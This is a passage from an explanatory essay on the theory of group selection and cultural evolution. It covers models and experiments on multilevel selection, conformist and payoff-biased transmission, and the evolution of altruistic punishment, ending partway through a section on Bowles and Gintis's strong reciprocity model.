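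A later and much-cited model by Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak (2006) appears to make group selection far easier. Groups in this model grow as their members reproduce. When a group reaches its maximum size n, it sometimes splits in two, and another group, chosen at random, dies out to make room. Cooperative groups grow faster and therefore split more often. If G is the number of groups, selection favours cooperation when

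b/c > 1 + n/G

With 100 groups of at most 100 members, a benefit just over twice the cost is enough for selection to favor cooperation. With 1,000 such groups, the benefit needs to be only 1.1 times the cost.

This low threshold follows from two assumptions: groups split so rarely that either cooperators or defectors have usually taken over a group before it splits, and nobody moves between groups. Nearly all variation therefore lies between groups, so F_ST is close to 1 and the condition F_ST > c/b requires little more than that b exceeds c. When Traulsen and Nowak added migration, the condition became b/c > 1 + z + n/G, where z is the average number of migrants a group sends out during its lifetime. If a group lasted ten generations and sent out one migrant in each, the threshold would be above 11. Like Maynard Smith's M, z combines migration with the lifespan of groups, and it is just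 as hard to keep low.

Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2018), in *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration*, follow a single altruistic mutant through a population with many groups. Groups compete to found the next generation's groups, members compete within groups, and then a fraction of everyone moves. They find two critical migration rates. Above the higher one, altruists always die out. Below the lower one, they have a chance of taking over, and in between they typically end up coexisting with egoists. When benefits add up as in the village example, the exact condition for altruists to spread is Hamilton's rule. Altruists can persist at considerably higher migration rates if they cooperate conditionally over many rounds, as in Schonmann and Boyd's model.

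### Beetles and hens

While theorists were calculating how rarely these conditions would occur in nature, experimenters were creating them deliberately. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14* describes the procedure as a simple extension of ordinary breeding. The experimenter measures a trait in many groups, lets the groups with the highest or lowest scores found the next generation, and checks whether the trait's average shifts.

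In the 1970s Michael Wade selected among whole populations of flour beetles, which eat their own species' eggs and pupae. He kept 48 small populations for each treatment, started each with 16 adults and counted the beetles after 37 days. In one treatment the largest populations supplied the founders of the next 48, and in another the smallest did. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, populations bred for large size averaged 178 beetles and those bred for small size averaged 20.

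Wade also kept populations in which every group founded one successor, so that only selection between individuals operated. These populations shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50. Cannibalism evidently benefited individuals within a population, but selection between populations, where it operated, was strong enough to prevent most of that decline.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, applied the method to laying hens. Hens that share a cage often peck each other to death, so farmers trim their beaks. A breeder who picks the best layer in each cage may be picking the bird that bullies the rest. Muir instead housed the daughters of each rooster together and kept or rejected whole families. Between the second and the sixth generation, annual mortality fell from 68 per cent to 8.8 per cent, close to the 9.1 per cent among unselected hens caged alone.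 Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, partly because the hens lived longer. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

Selection between groups succeeded in every laboratory experiment that the geneticist Charles Goodnight reviewed, according to Prosocial World. Group selection can therefore work in principle, but the experimenters created conditions that are rare in nature. Wade's populations exchanged no migrants and started from a few founders, and he chose which of them would reproduce. Muir's cages differed genetically because each held a single family, so his method is selection among groups of kin. The experiments show what happens when F_ST stays high, but not how often that happens in nature.

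### Two ways of counting

Muir's hens can be explained by group selection or by kin selection. In 1975 Hamilton, who had doubted group selection in 1963, showed that the two explanations are not fundamentally different. He derived his rule, rb > c, again, this time from the Price equation.

In the two villages, altruists live on average in a village where 68 per cent of people are altruists, because eight of the ten altruists live in the first village. Egoists live on average in a village where 32 per cent are altruists. The difference between these shares, which count each person as a member of their own village, is 0.36. This is r in the general version of Hamilton's rule, and it equals F_ST. Multiplying r by the benefit of 0.5 gives 0.18, which is more than the cost of 0.1, so altruism should spread. It does, because the average altruist has 1.24 children and the average egoist 1.16.

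One method compares the average altruist with the average egoist across the whole population, and the other compares villages and then people within villages. Both give 51.7 per cent. Henrich describes three such accounting methods, which track inclusive fitness (a person's own reproduction plus the effects on others' reproduction, weighted by relatedness), individual fitness, or selection within and between groups. He holds that any solution found with one can be found with the others.

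He demonstrates this with tit for tat, which most people regard as enlightened self-interest. Suppose helping takes 1.5 from the giver and gives the partner 2.5, which reproduces Henrich's figures. People play in pairs for T rounds. Each pair counts as a group, and three kinds of pair are equally common.

| Pair | Payoffs after T rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two tit-for-tat players | T each | T |
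| One tit-for-tat player, one defector | −1.5 and 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Two defectors | 0 each | 0 |

In the mixed pair, the tit-for-tat player helps once, gets nothing back and stops. The share of tit-for-tat players in the three pairs is 1, 0.5 and 0, so the between-group variance is 0.167. A pair of tit-for-tat players earns T more than a pair of defectors, where T is the number of rounds, so the between-group part is 0.167·T. Within the mixed pair, the tit-for-tat player earns 4 less than the defector. Multiplying this difference by that pair's variance of 0.25 and averaging over the three pairs gives a within-group part of −0.33. Tit for tat spreads if the sum of the two parts is positive, which requires more than two rounds. If the pairs formed at random, half of them would be mixed, and tit for tat would need more than four rounds to spread.

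The within-group part is never positive, because a tit-for-tat player can tie with a partner but never beat one. In this accounting, reciprocity evolves entirely through selection between pairs, even though it looks selfish when one adds up each player's winnings. Henrich argues that nobody can consistently accept reciprocity and reject group selection as illogical, though he does not recommend analyzing reciprocity this way.

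Smith points out that the two traditions also use the word "altruism" differently. Group selectionists count weak altruists as altruists because they do worse than the free riders around them. Kin selectionists don't, because weak altruists gain from their own help. Despite this difference, both traditions predict the same change in gene frequencies.

Researchers still dispute whether the equivalence is complete. Smith reports positions ranging from full mathematical equivalence to equivalence only under narrow conditions. Both sides accept the equivalence when costs and benefits simply add up. They disagree about cases where the value of help depends on what others do, as when a second hunter makes the first one's effort worthwhile. The b and c in Hamilton's rule are then no longer fixed numbers. Supporters of equivalence calculate them by regression, as averages over the current population.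 Critics reply that these averages change with the composition of the population, so they no longer describe anything an individual does.

Some biologists regard equivalence as irrelevant. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, argues that Hamilton's rule combines three processes: selection between groups, selection between individuals, and inheritance. Separating them lets researchers measure each one. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, likewise focus on the research questions each approach serves rather than the mathematics.

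Because kin selection and group selection are equivalent, genetic group selection cannot explain cooperation in large human groups if kin selection cannot. Low relatedness among the thousand farmers on the canal is the same thing as low F_ST between canal communities. If the farmers are too distantly related for kin selection to favor digging, the communities are also too genetically similar for competition between them to spread a gene for digging.

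## How learned norms keep groups different, 1982 to 2011

Newcomers to a village keep their genes but can learn its norms. Using a model built on this contrast, Boyd and Richerson suggested in 1982 that competition between groups can favour learned cooperation even in groups far too large for genetic group selection, provided that learning restores the differences between groups as fast as migration reduces them.

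### A second inheritance system

Boyd and Richerson's approach became known as dual inheritance theory because it treats culture as a second inheritance system alongside genes. They set it out at length in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, drawing on earlier mathematical work by the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman.

People get all their genes at once from two parents, but they learn customs from parents, other adults and peers, and can later change their minds. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (Kunst and Mesoudi, 2024), a review of how immigrants and their hosts influence each other, reports that children learn first from their parents but mainly from others by adolescence. A new custom can therefore spread to nearly everyone in a group in less than a generation.

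Henrich applies the Price equation to customs by replacing a person's number of children with "cultural fitness", a measure of how much that person's behavior influences what people do later. A childless elder whom everyone imitates has high cultural fitness.

Learning from many people does not by itself keep groups different. Suppose that 95 per cent of the adults in a village dig and the other 5 per cent are immigrants who don't. Of 100 children, 95 have local parents and five have immigrant parents. If each child copies an adult at random, then on average 4.75 of the immigrants' children become diggers, but 4.75 of the local children become non-diggers. The share of diggers is still 95 per cent, and another 5 per cent of immigrants who don't dig will lower it to about 90 per cent. With random copying, migration erases differences in custom exactly as fast as genetic differences, even though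 nearly all the immigrants' children adopt the local custom. For groups to stay different despite migration, some bias in whom or what people copy has to favour local ways.

### Copying the majority

Boyd and Richerson's best-known proposed explanation for why groups stay different is conformist transmission, a tendency to adopt the most common behaviour more often than its frequency alone would predict. Suppose each learner watches three adults, two of whom dig. A learner who copies one of them at random has a two-thirds chance of digging, and a conformist has a higher chance. The strength of the bias is measured by D, a number between 0 and 1.

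| Diggers among the three adults | Chance of digging, random copying (D = 0) | Chance of digging, D = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 23% |
| 2 | 67% | 77% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

Averaging over all the trios that a learner might meet gives the share of diggers in the next round of learning:

p' = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is positive when diggers are in the majority and negative when they are in the minority, so the bias makes the more common behaviour even more common. The middle factor, p(1 − p), is zero when everybody behaves alike, because there is only one behaviour to copy. With D = 0.3, a village in which 80 per cent dig moves to about 83 per cent.

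Now take two villages that mirror each other, with a share p of diggers in one and 1 − p in the other. After each round of learning they exchange a share m of their members. Let d be the distance of each village from 50 per cent. Conformity multiplies d by 1 + D/2 − 2D·d², and the exchange multiplies it by 1 − 2m, because each village loses some of its own people and gains the same number from its opposite. The term with d² can only make d smaller, so the difference between the villages lasts only if

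(1 − 2m)(1 + D/2) > 1

If 5 per cent move in each round and people copy at random, the left-hand side is 0.9, so the difference shrinks by a tenth each round. With D = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035, so the difference survives.

| Rounds of learning and migration | Diggers in the two villages, D = 0 | Diggers in the two villages, D = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% |
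| 1 | 95% and 5% | 95% and 5% |
| 4 | 83% and 17% | 87% and 13% |
| 10 | 67% and 33% | 81% and 19% |
| 40 | 51% and 49% | 76% and 24% |
| Long run | 50% and 50% | 75% and 25% |

In the conformist calculation, F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups, is about 0.26 in the long run. For genes, Wright's formula gave about 0.005 in groups of 1,000 breeding adults with 5 per cent immigration. The conformist calculation does not include group size, and the 1982 model assumed infinitely large groups, where chance would produce no genetic differences between groups.

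The bias has to be fairly strong, however. With 5 per cent migration, D must exceed 0.22. A bias of 0.3 no longer keeps groups different once migration passes 6.5 per cent, and even the strongest possible bias fails at about 17 per cent. But these migration rates are per round of learning, and people may reconsider their habits many times in a generation, so the outcome depends on how fast people learn compared with how fast they move. If they reconsider once a year and 5 per cent of them move in 25 years, only 0.2 per cent move per round, and a D of just over 0.008 is enough.

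Conformity can protect altruism. Suppose people also tend to imitate those who do well, which lowers the altruists' share, p, by s·p(1 − p) in each round because free riders do better. With conformity of strength D, the share then changes by p(1 − p)[D(2p − 1) − s]. Without conformity, it falls in every village. If D is 0.3 and s is 0.1, it falls in villages where fewer than two thirds are altruists and rises in villages where more are. A few free riders therefore do not spread in a village of altruists, even though they do better.

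People may have become conformists for reasons other than cooperation. If each of eleven neighbours has a 60 per cent chance of having found the better crop, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, so copying the majority beats copying one neighbour at random. In Henrich and Boyd's 1998 models, genes for conformist learning can outcompete genes for relying on one's own judgement when environments vary from place to place and over time. In Henrich's account, conformity preserves group differences as a by-product.

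### Several stable equilibria

Conformity can produce several stable equilibria, which are states a group returns to after a small disturbance. Rules that help people coordinate can do the same. A convention of driving on the left or on the right is stable once everyone follows it, because a foreigner who drives on the other side has a strong reason to switch.

Henrich gives a genetic example in which two groups of early humans are just beginning to communicate. A few mutants in the first group use gestures, and a few in the second use sounds. Each mutation helps its carriers only if others in the group share it, so natural selection spreads each one until everyone in the first group gestures and everyone in the second speaks. Speech works in the dark and leaves the hands free, so the speakers may do better as a group. But a speaker who joins the gesturers has nobody to talk to, so migration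 cannot easily mix the two systems.

Without conformity or sanctions, free riders do better than altruists in every group, so selection within groups reduces altruism in all of them and, like migration, makes them more alike. When conformity or sanctions create two stable equilibria, selection within groups pushes groups near different equilibria in opposite directions, which counteracts migration. The usual objection to group selection is then much weaker, because groups no longer need to be small or isolated, as long as the pull towards the local norm is stronger than the inflow of other norms.

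In 1990, Boyd and Richerson modeled groups that sometimes collapse and leave land for others to settle. In their model, a norm that makes collapse less likely can spread even if groups are large, migration is substantial, and collapse scatters a group's members without killing them. This requires most settlers on vacant land to come from a single surviving group, since a mixture from many groups could end up with a different norm. It also requires learning or selection within groups to be strong compared with migration.

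Choosing among stable norms is easier for group selection than spreading altruism. Someone who follows a common norm does not lose by it, so competition between groups only has to decide which of several stable norms prevails. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* that reciprocity, reputation and punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, from ruthless spite to generosity. A village may therefore be stuck with a norm that harms everyone in it.

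Groups must also come to differ in the first place. Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways in which a group might move from one equilibrium to another. First, it can shift by chance, since people copy imperfectly and a small group may happen to learn from unusual members, though this becomes unlikely in large groups. Second, a norm can spread along with something else. In their example, hunters and warriors have the most prestige in a lakeside village, and low-status men run a small fishing cooperative. When the weather changes and fish become the main source of protein, the other villagers begin to imitate the fishermen and may pick up their cooperative habits along with their fishing skills. Third, a shared experience can change many minds at once, as defeat in the Second World War seems to have turned Japan from militarism towards pacifism. The second and third ways also work in large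 groups.

### Copying successful and similar people

Payoff-biased transmission, the tendency to copy people who are doing well, can sustain or destroy a norm. In a village that tolerates people who skip the shared digging, those people have more grain, so copying the successful spreads free riding. If their neighbours refuse to trade with them, the people who dig do better and digging spreads.

People often can't tell why someone succeeds. Henrich argues that they therefore watch whom others defer to and copy many of these prestigious people's habits, including some that had nothing to do with their success. When business students played a market game in which they could see each other's results, they tended to copy the players who had done well, even though they were competing with them. Studies of farmers and others also find that new methods spread sooner when respected local people adopt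 them early.

Copying whoever is most successful could also spread norms across a border and make groups more alike. This is less likely if people prefer to copy successful people who resemble them. That preference makes sense because a method that works for someone in very different circumstances may fail in the learner's own. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1987 that copying people who are both successful and similar can keep groups distinct even when many people migrate between them.

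Learners can use dress, dialect and other ethnic markers to identify people similar to themselves. If one people divides a harvest equally and its neighbours divide it by the hours worked, partners who expect different rules will quarrel, so each person does best by dealing with and learning from people who follow the same rule. People cannot see which rule a stranger follows, but if dress and rules tend to go together, those who use dress as a guide avoid learning the wrong rule. Richard McElreath, Boyd and Richerson found in a 2003 model that natural selection favours paying attention to such markers. When Henrich reviewed the evidence that year, nobody had tested whether ethnic markers guide imitation, though psychologists had found that people prefer to imitate those similar to themselves in other ways.

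People may also match the majority just to fit in, which psychologists call normative conformity. The best-known examples come from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people gave obviously wrong answers because everyone else in the room had. Unlike conformist transmission, normative conformity may leave a person's opinion unchanged. It still makes behaviour within a group more uniform, and children who see the behaviour may assume it reflects sincere belief. Henrich thinks normative conformity probably arose later than conformist transmission, as a way to avoid punishment and be accepted as a member of the group.

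### Evidence from experiments and migrants

Experiments support the assumption that people conform, though mainly when they are unsure. In studies that Henrich cites, people imitated more as a task became harder and the money at stake grew, even when their choices were private. Kunst and Mesoudi report that most people facing an uncertain task copy the majority disproportionately, as the theory requires. In another experiment they describe, participants who moved to a new group adopted its majority behaviour and benefited, because the group had already learned what worked there.

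Many findings about conformity do not separate disproportionate copying from ordinary copying. A newcomer who has a 60 per cent chance of using chopsticks in a country where 60 per cent of people use them is copying at random. Only a higher chance would help to preserve the country's eating habits. Laboratory tasks also do not show that people copy disproportionately when learning about costly duties, where they can see that others do less and have more.

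Migrants provide a test outside the laboratory. Kunst and Mesoudi put the number of international migrants at 281 million, about 3.6 per cent of the world's population. Most immigrants combine parts of their own culture with parts of the majority's. Their children's values typically fall between their parents' and the locals'. The children often learn collectivist values, which put the family or group first, from their parents, but their individualism depends more on schooling and the media in the country where they live.

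People often benefit from adopting local ways. In one hiring study, employers from the majority population chose 60 per cent of the minority applicants who seemed to have assimilated, 42 per cent of those who combined both cultures and 23 per cent of those who kept to their own. These figures fit payoff-biased learning, but they also show that part of the payoff comes from how other people react.

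Groups may stay different even if immigrants' children move only halfway from their parents' culture to the local one. Suppose that 5 per cent of a group's members are new immigrants in each generation, that each generation of their descendants closes half of the remaining gap, and that the locals do not change. The group's average then moves only about a tenth of the way towards the immigrants' culture of origin, and stays there. The assumption about the locals is the weak point, because majority populations also adopt parts of immigrants' culture. Kunst and Mesoudi point out that researchers have rarely studied this.

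Conformity can also work against assimilation, because people conform to those they see. Immigrants' values move less towards the majority's when many people of the same origin live nearby. Some minorities deliberately avoid majority customs and may shun members who adopt them. Cultural differences can then persist between neighbourhoods rather than between countries, which leaves fewer differences for competition between countries to act on.

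### When culture makes altruism harder

Culture does not always favour cooperation. Lehmann, Feldman and Foster (2008), in *Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping*, compared genetic and cultural transmission directly. Their model starts from groups of fixed size, much like Taylor's patches. Helping has a cost c for the helper and a benefit b shared by the other members. With ordinary inheritance from parents, Taylor's exact balance applies, and such help never spreads.

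They first assumed that helping affects how many children people have, while adults sometimes copy each other's customs without regard to success. Suppose that each person copies a single leader with probability t and a random member of the group otherwise. Two members of a large group then both copy the leader with probability t², however large the group is. Altruism spreads if

c/b < m(2 − m)t² / (1 − (1 − m)²t²)

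With 5 per cent migration, the benefit has to be about 3.4 times the cost if t = 0.9, and about 32 times the cost if t = 0.5. More migration lowers the required benefit, because learners copy the leader after the migrants have arrived, and successful groups send more of their surplus children elsewhere. With 20 per cent migration and t = 0.9, it falls to 1.7 times the cost. In this version, culture makes altruism easier to explain, as Boyd and Richerson had argued.

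The result reverses if helping has no effect on reproduction and spreads only because people copy those who earn more. A helper makes his neighbours richer, and they compete with him for imitators. In the genetic model, migration relieves part of this competition, since a child who leaves no longer competes at home. But a person whose idea is copied by a stranger stays and keeps competing at home. With 5 per cent mixing, the weight of local competition is therefore 0.95, compared with 0.90 in the genetic model. This is enough to upset that model's exact balance, so costly helping can never spread.

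In groups of ten with 5 per cent mixing, the condition that Lehmann and colleagues derive implies that a habit of harming neighbours at a loss to oneself can spread if each unit of payoff given up reduces the others' combined payoff by more than about 19.5 units. Similarly, a trader who pays to wreck the neighbouring stalls can become the most successful in the street, and others then imitate him.

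A companion paper, *The co-evolution of culturally inherited altruistic helping and cultural transmission* (Lehmann and Feldman 2008), examined conformity. It assumed that groups dissolve in every generation and that new ones form at random. In one simulation, a fifth of the people started as altruists and a fifth as strong conformists, the groups had five members, and the benefit was a hundred times the cost. Altruism still died out. Altruists initially formed a majority in only about 6 per cent of groups, so conformists in the other groups abandoned altruism. When the same learners copied without a conformist bias, altruism took over.

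Lehmann and Feldman found that learners who copied a leader did better, because a leader can be an altruist even when altruists are rare. Altruism could then spread in groups of any size. They concluded that people are more likely to learn altruism by copying leaders than by copying whatever is popular. The benefits of helping did little to spread the habit of copying a leader, however, so the habit must have some other advantage. This is consistent with Boyd and Richerson's account, in which people conform because it helps them to learn.

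### The reply of 2011

Boyd and colleagues accept that these results are correct for the models that produced them. They reply that they never claimed every kind of culture favours cooperation, and they trace the disagreement to three assumptions.

In the 2008 models, altruists do worse than free riders in every group. Boyd and Richerson mostly study norms that benefit their followers once enough others follow them, so anyone who breaks a common norm does worse. In another 2008 paper, Lehmann and others examined norms of this kind, but they still assumed that learning is weak compared with mixing between groups.

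Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people with two norms, each of which gives a higher payoff when it is common. In each period, 2 per cent of the learners looked outside their own group for someone to copy. When payoffs influenced learners only weakly, relatedness within groups, which is close to F_ST in groups of this size, settled at about 0.2. When payoffs influenced them strongly, it stayed at about 0.8, because most groups held almost entirely to one norm or the other.

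Group size also affects the two kinds of relatedness differently. With weak learning, people in a group resemble each other because they copied the same person, directly or through others, and this becomes less likely as the group grows. The approximation for this case, 1/(nm(2 − m)), gives a relatedness of about 0.25 for groups of 100 and 0.025 for groups of 1,000. With strong learning, people resemble each other because they all adjust to the same local norm, so relatedness stays high even in groups of 10,000.

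The third assumption is about how quickly groups mix. In the 2008 conformity model, groups dissolve every generation, so a group that happens to have an altruistic majority breaks up before conformity can preserve that majority. If groups last and mix slowly, the majority persists, and the norm can spread from one such group.

When learning is weak, a norm that is good for groups can spread everywhere as long as its average effect is positive. But if learning is strong, the norm can stay common in one group without spreading, because anyone who takes it elsewhere joins a minority and does badly. Boyd and colleagues therefore need another process, such as the replacement of failing groups or imitation among close neighbours, to explain how the norm spreads between groups.

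Which model fits humans is an empirical question, and the reply is strongest on the scale of cultural differences. Joseph Henrich and James Broesch asked 146 people in a Fijian village of 210 whom they would go to for advice on fishing, growing yams and medicinal plants. The answers imply that two villagers would learn from the same person with a probability of about 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the subject and the year. That is higher than the villagers' average genetic relatedness of 0.018, but far lower than it would be if everyone learned from a single leader. If 0.05 replaces t² in the formula for copying leaders, and 5 per cent migrate, the benefit of altruism has to be nearly 200 times its cost.

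Imitation of leaders is even less likely to explain differences between larger populations. Among Australian foragers, groups with a common language and culture typically had 500 to 5,000 members, while bands had perhaps 10 to 100. If everyone in a band copied one person, bands would differ from each other, but most of the variation would lie within the larger groups. The four million Kamba in East Africa also did not come to share a language and many beliefs by imitating a handful of people. Boyd and colleagues allow that the 2008 models might describe differences between neighbouring bands or villages, or an earlier period before people had self-enforcing norms.

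The border between the Romance and Germanic languages is a striking example of persistence. It still runs roughly where the Roman advance stopped two thousand years ago, despite large movements of people across it. Norms and economic behaviour also differ across it. But language is the easiest case for the theory, because speaking differently from the neighbours puts the speaker at an immediate disadvantage. By contrast, a farmer who doesn't help dig a shared canal saves a day's work, so a norm of digging can last only if the tendency to conform outweighs that advantage or the other farmers penalise idleness.

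## Punishment and the stability of costly cooperation, 1992 to 2012

When people copy the prosperous, shirking of canal work spreads unless conformity is strong enough to stop it. From the 1990s onwards, Boyd, Richerson, Henrich and several economists worked out how punishment could help sustain cooperation, and who would bear the burden of punishing.

### How strong conformity must be

Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, put the two ways of learning into one equation. If p is the share of people who cooperate, each round of learning changes it by

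Δp = p(1 − p)[(1 − α)·g + α(2p − 1)]

Here g is the payoff advantage of cooperators over defectors, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and α is the weight that learners give to how common a behavior is rather than to its payoff.

Without punishment, g is at its worst value, −1. When nearly everyone cooperates, 2p − 1 is close to 1, so cooperation holds only if α is greater than 1 − α, that is, greater than one half. Learners that conformist would never adopt a better crop or tool while it was still rare. Since customs do change, Henrich and Boyd consider such a high α extremely unlikely.

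The figure of one half depends partly on how the model scales payoffs. When cooperation is the only thing at stake, its cost is the largest payoff difference in the model and counts as 1, whether it is a minute's work or death in battle. Henrich and Boyd accept that conformity can sustain a small sacrifice, but a larger one, such as a day's digging that brings the digger almost nothing, is harder to explain this way.

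### Second-order free riders

On the canal with a thousand farmers, an idle farmer gains 0.995 units of grain. If each of the other 999 takes 0.002 units from him, he loses about 2 units and would have done better to work. Suppose each farmer who imposes a fine loses the equivalent of 0.001 units in time and quarrels. This is altruistic punishment, because the punisher bears this loss and everyone who uses the canal benefits.

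A farmer who works but leaves the fining to others is a second-order free rider. He saves the 0.001 units he would have spent on fining, and the total fine hardly changes. Since he does slightly better than the punishers, others copy him, and once fewer than half of the villagers impose fines, farmers again do better by not working. The village could also fine those who don't fine, but that has a cost too, so the same problem arises at every further level.

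Henrich and Boyd were dissatisfied with the usual explanations of how punishment sustains cooperation. Some authors assumed that a state does the punishing, but people cooperated before there were states. Others assumed that punishment costs nothing, but any cost, however small, brings back the problem of why anyone would punish. A third group assumed an endless chain of punishment, in which people punish those who fail to punish, and so on. Henrich and Boyd thought this looked like a mathematical trick.

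In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) modeled "moralistic" individuals who punish defectors and also anyone who fails to punish. Once such individuals are common, everybody does best by complying.

"Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" (Boyd and Richerson 1992) argues that punishment can stabilize a behavior whether or not it benefits the group. An idle farmer gets the same share of the canal's water as those who dig, so he does better by digging only if the total fine for idleness exceeds what he loses by digging. A village that fines idlers 2 units can keep its canal open, and with the same fines it can make every farmer burn a unit of grain at midsummer. *Reciprocity* (Guala 2012), a philosopher's critique of this research, gives the example of an aggressive gang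 of moralists who keep a community from adopting a better practice because it departs from what they consider correct.

### Why weak conformity is enough

Henrich and Boyd found a way to end the regress in which each level of punishment needs another to enforce it. People need to punish only when somebody breaks the rule, and in a group where nearly everyone obeys, that happens only by mistake. A second-order free rider, who contributes but does not punish, therefore saves much less than someone who does not contribute. Someone who fails to punish second-order free riders saves even less, because such punishment is called for only when one person has failed to contribute and another has failed to punish them.

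In a hypothetical group of 20, work costs 10 units, a fine takes 1 unit from the offender and costs the punisher 0.5, and people fail to do what they intended 1 per cent of the time. Everyone starts out working and punishing those who don't work, those who fail to punish them, and so on.

| Duty | Saved by neglecting it, if nobody punishes neglect | Weight of conformity (α) needed to sustain it |
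|---|---|---|
| Work | about 10 | 50% |
| Fine those who don't work | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Fine those who don't fine idlers | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Fine those who neglect the previous duty | 0.004 | 0.02% |

However weak conformity is, at some order it outweighs the savings from neglecting a duty. If α is 0.05 per cent, conformity alone can sustain only the last duty in the table. Nearly everyone then fines those who neglect the second-to-last duty, so a person who neglects it saves 0.02 units and loses almost 20. Copying the successful therefore favours performing that duty too, which in turn protects the one above it. The same process repeats up to the top of the table, where an idler saves 10 units and loses almost 20.

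The savings shrink from one order to the next only if mistakes are rarer than one per group. In a village of a thousand with the same error rate, about ten people fail to work each time, so there is always somebody to fine, and the second-order duty costs about as much as the first. This is less of a problem than one might expect, because the 0.5 per cent needed to sustain first-order punishment does not depend on group size.

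Conformity can also make up for fines that are too small. If the fines add up to only 80 per cent of the cost of working, cooperation is still stable when α, the strength of conformity, is above about 17 per cent. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this may be why Americans pay more tax than the expected penalties would justify, and why people vote.

Henrich and Boyd thought that conformity might never have evolved if dilemmas of cooperation had been the only problem people faced. Guzmán, Rodríguez-Sickert and Rowthorn disputed this in *When in Rome, do as the Romans* (2006), finding that conformity can evolve even then.

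The argument explains why cooperation lasts in a group that already has it, but a group in which nobody works and nobody fines others is just as stable. In the example with one order of punishment, mistakes and fines reduce each member's payoff by about half a unit, so the cooperative group is richer if each person's work produces more than about 10.5 units in total. Henrich and Boyd relied on competition between groups to explain how the richer state becomes common.

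### The simulation of 2003

Boyd and Richerson, with the economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, simulated competition between groups in 2003 without including conformity. The simulated people copy those who do well, so contests between groups have to make up for what punishers lose by punishing.

The simulation has three types of people. Defectors never contribute. Cooperators contribute but don't punish, which makes them second-order free riders. Punishers contribute and punish every defector in their group. In *Model 11*, a tutorial in which Alex Mesoudi rebuilds the simulation in code, everyone starts each period with a payoff of 1, and contributing lowers it by 0.2. For each defector in the group, a punisher lowers the defector's payoff by 0.8/n and their own by 0.2/n, where n is the size of the group. The table gives the payoffs in three groups of four when nobody makes a mistake.

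| Group | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cooperators, 2 defectors | – | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 punishers, 2 defectors | 0.7 | – | 0.6 |
| 2 punishers, 1 cooperator, 1 defector | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In the last group the punishers have made defection the worst choice, and the cooperator benefits most.

Next, each person meets someone they might copy, who belongs to their own group 99 per cent of the time. The chance of copying is that person's payoff divided by the sum of the two payoffs. Then the groups pair off at random, and each pair has a 1.5 per cent chance of a contest, a figure Boyd and his co-authors based on estimates of conflict in small-scale societies. The group with fewer defectors tends to win. If d₁ and d₂ are the shares of defectors in the two groups, the first wins with probability 1/2 + (d₂ − d₁)/2. The losing group becomes a copy of the winner. Finally,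 1 per cent of people switch type at random.

Mesoudi's run begins with 128 groups of four, one of punishers and 127 of defectors. Contributors fail to contribute 2 per cent of the time. If one of the four punishers becomes a defector, the other three cut his payoff to 0.4 while theirs falls to 0.75, so he copies one of them with a probability of about 65 per cent. The group therefore tends to return to all punishers. It wins 99 out of 100 contests with groups of defectors, and each losing group becomes a group of punishers. If nothing else disturbed them, groups of punishers would at first double in number about every 47 periods.

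In the last 1,000 of the 2,000 periods, 84 per cent of people were contributors, and slightly more than half of them were punishers. Most groups consisted almost entirely of one type. Mesoudi then used groups of 32 and removed one part of the model at a time.

| Groups of 32 | Share of cooperators and punishers |
|---|---|
| All parts of the model | 70% |
| No punishment | 10% |
| No contests between groups | 16% |
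| 5% instead of 1% learn from outsiders | 42% |

Each figure comes from a single run. Boyd and his co-authors averaged ten runs for every setting, with groups of up to 256, and found the same pattern. Cooperation declines as groups grow. Without punishment it survives only in small groups, but with punishment and frequent contests it stays common even in large ones.

Punishment makes such a difference because punishers lose less when fewer people defect. A cooperator's payoff is 0.2 below that of an unpunished defector, however rare defectors are. A punisher's payoff is only about 0.004 below that of a cooperator who doesn't punish when the only offences are mistakes. A person who meets someone of the better-off type copies them with a probability of about 56 per cent in the first case and 50.1 per cent in the second. Rare contests between groups can offset the punisher's disadvantage, but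 they can offset the cooperator's only in small groups.

This advantage disappears if punishers bear a cost even when there is nobody to punish, as a village does when it employs a constable. *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (Cooney, 2024) reports that Boyd and his co-authors found that such a fixed cost made punishment harder to sustain. The fall to 42 per cent in the table shows another weakness. In the model, only punishment within groups and the copying of whole groups restore differences between groups, so a little more learning from outsiders does great damage.

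Cooney replaced the simulation with a partial differential equation that describes how the distribution of groups changes over time when there are infinitely many groups and each is infinitely large. One term moves each group towards whichever type does better inside it, and another lets the winners of contests replace the losers. When the share of defectors decides the contests, Cooney's results agree with the simulation about the effects of making punishment harsher or more costly. When average payoff decides them, making punishment harsher can leave the population poorer in the long run until punishment is harsh enough, after which it makes the population richer. Raising the cost of punishing can even make punishers more common, though the population earns less.

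### Punishers who need no wars

*The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (Bowles and Gintis 2003) presents another model, in which groups do not fight. Punishers drive shirkers out of the group, and the outcasts live alone for a while, at a disadvantage, before another group admits them. Bowles and Gintis use "strong reciprocity" to mean people's disposition to cooperate and to punish those who don't, even when this leaves them worse off overall.

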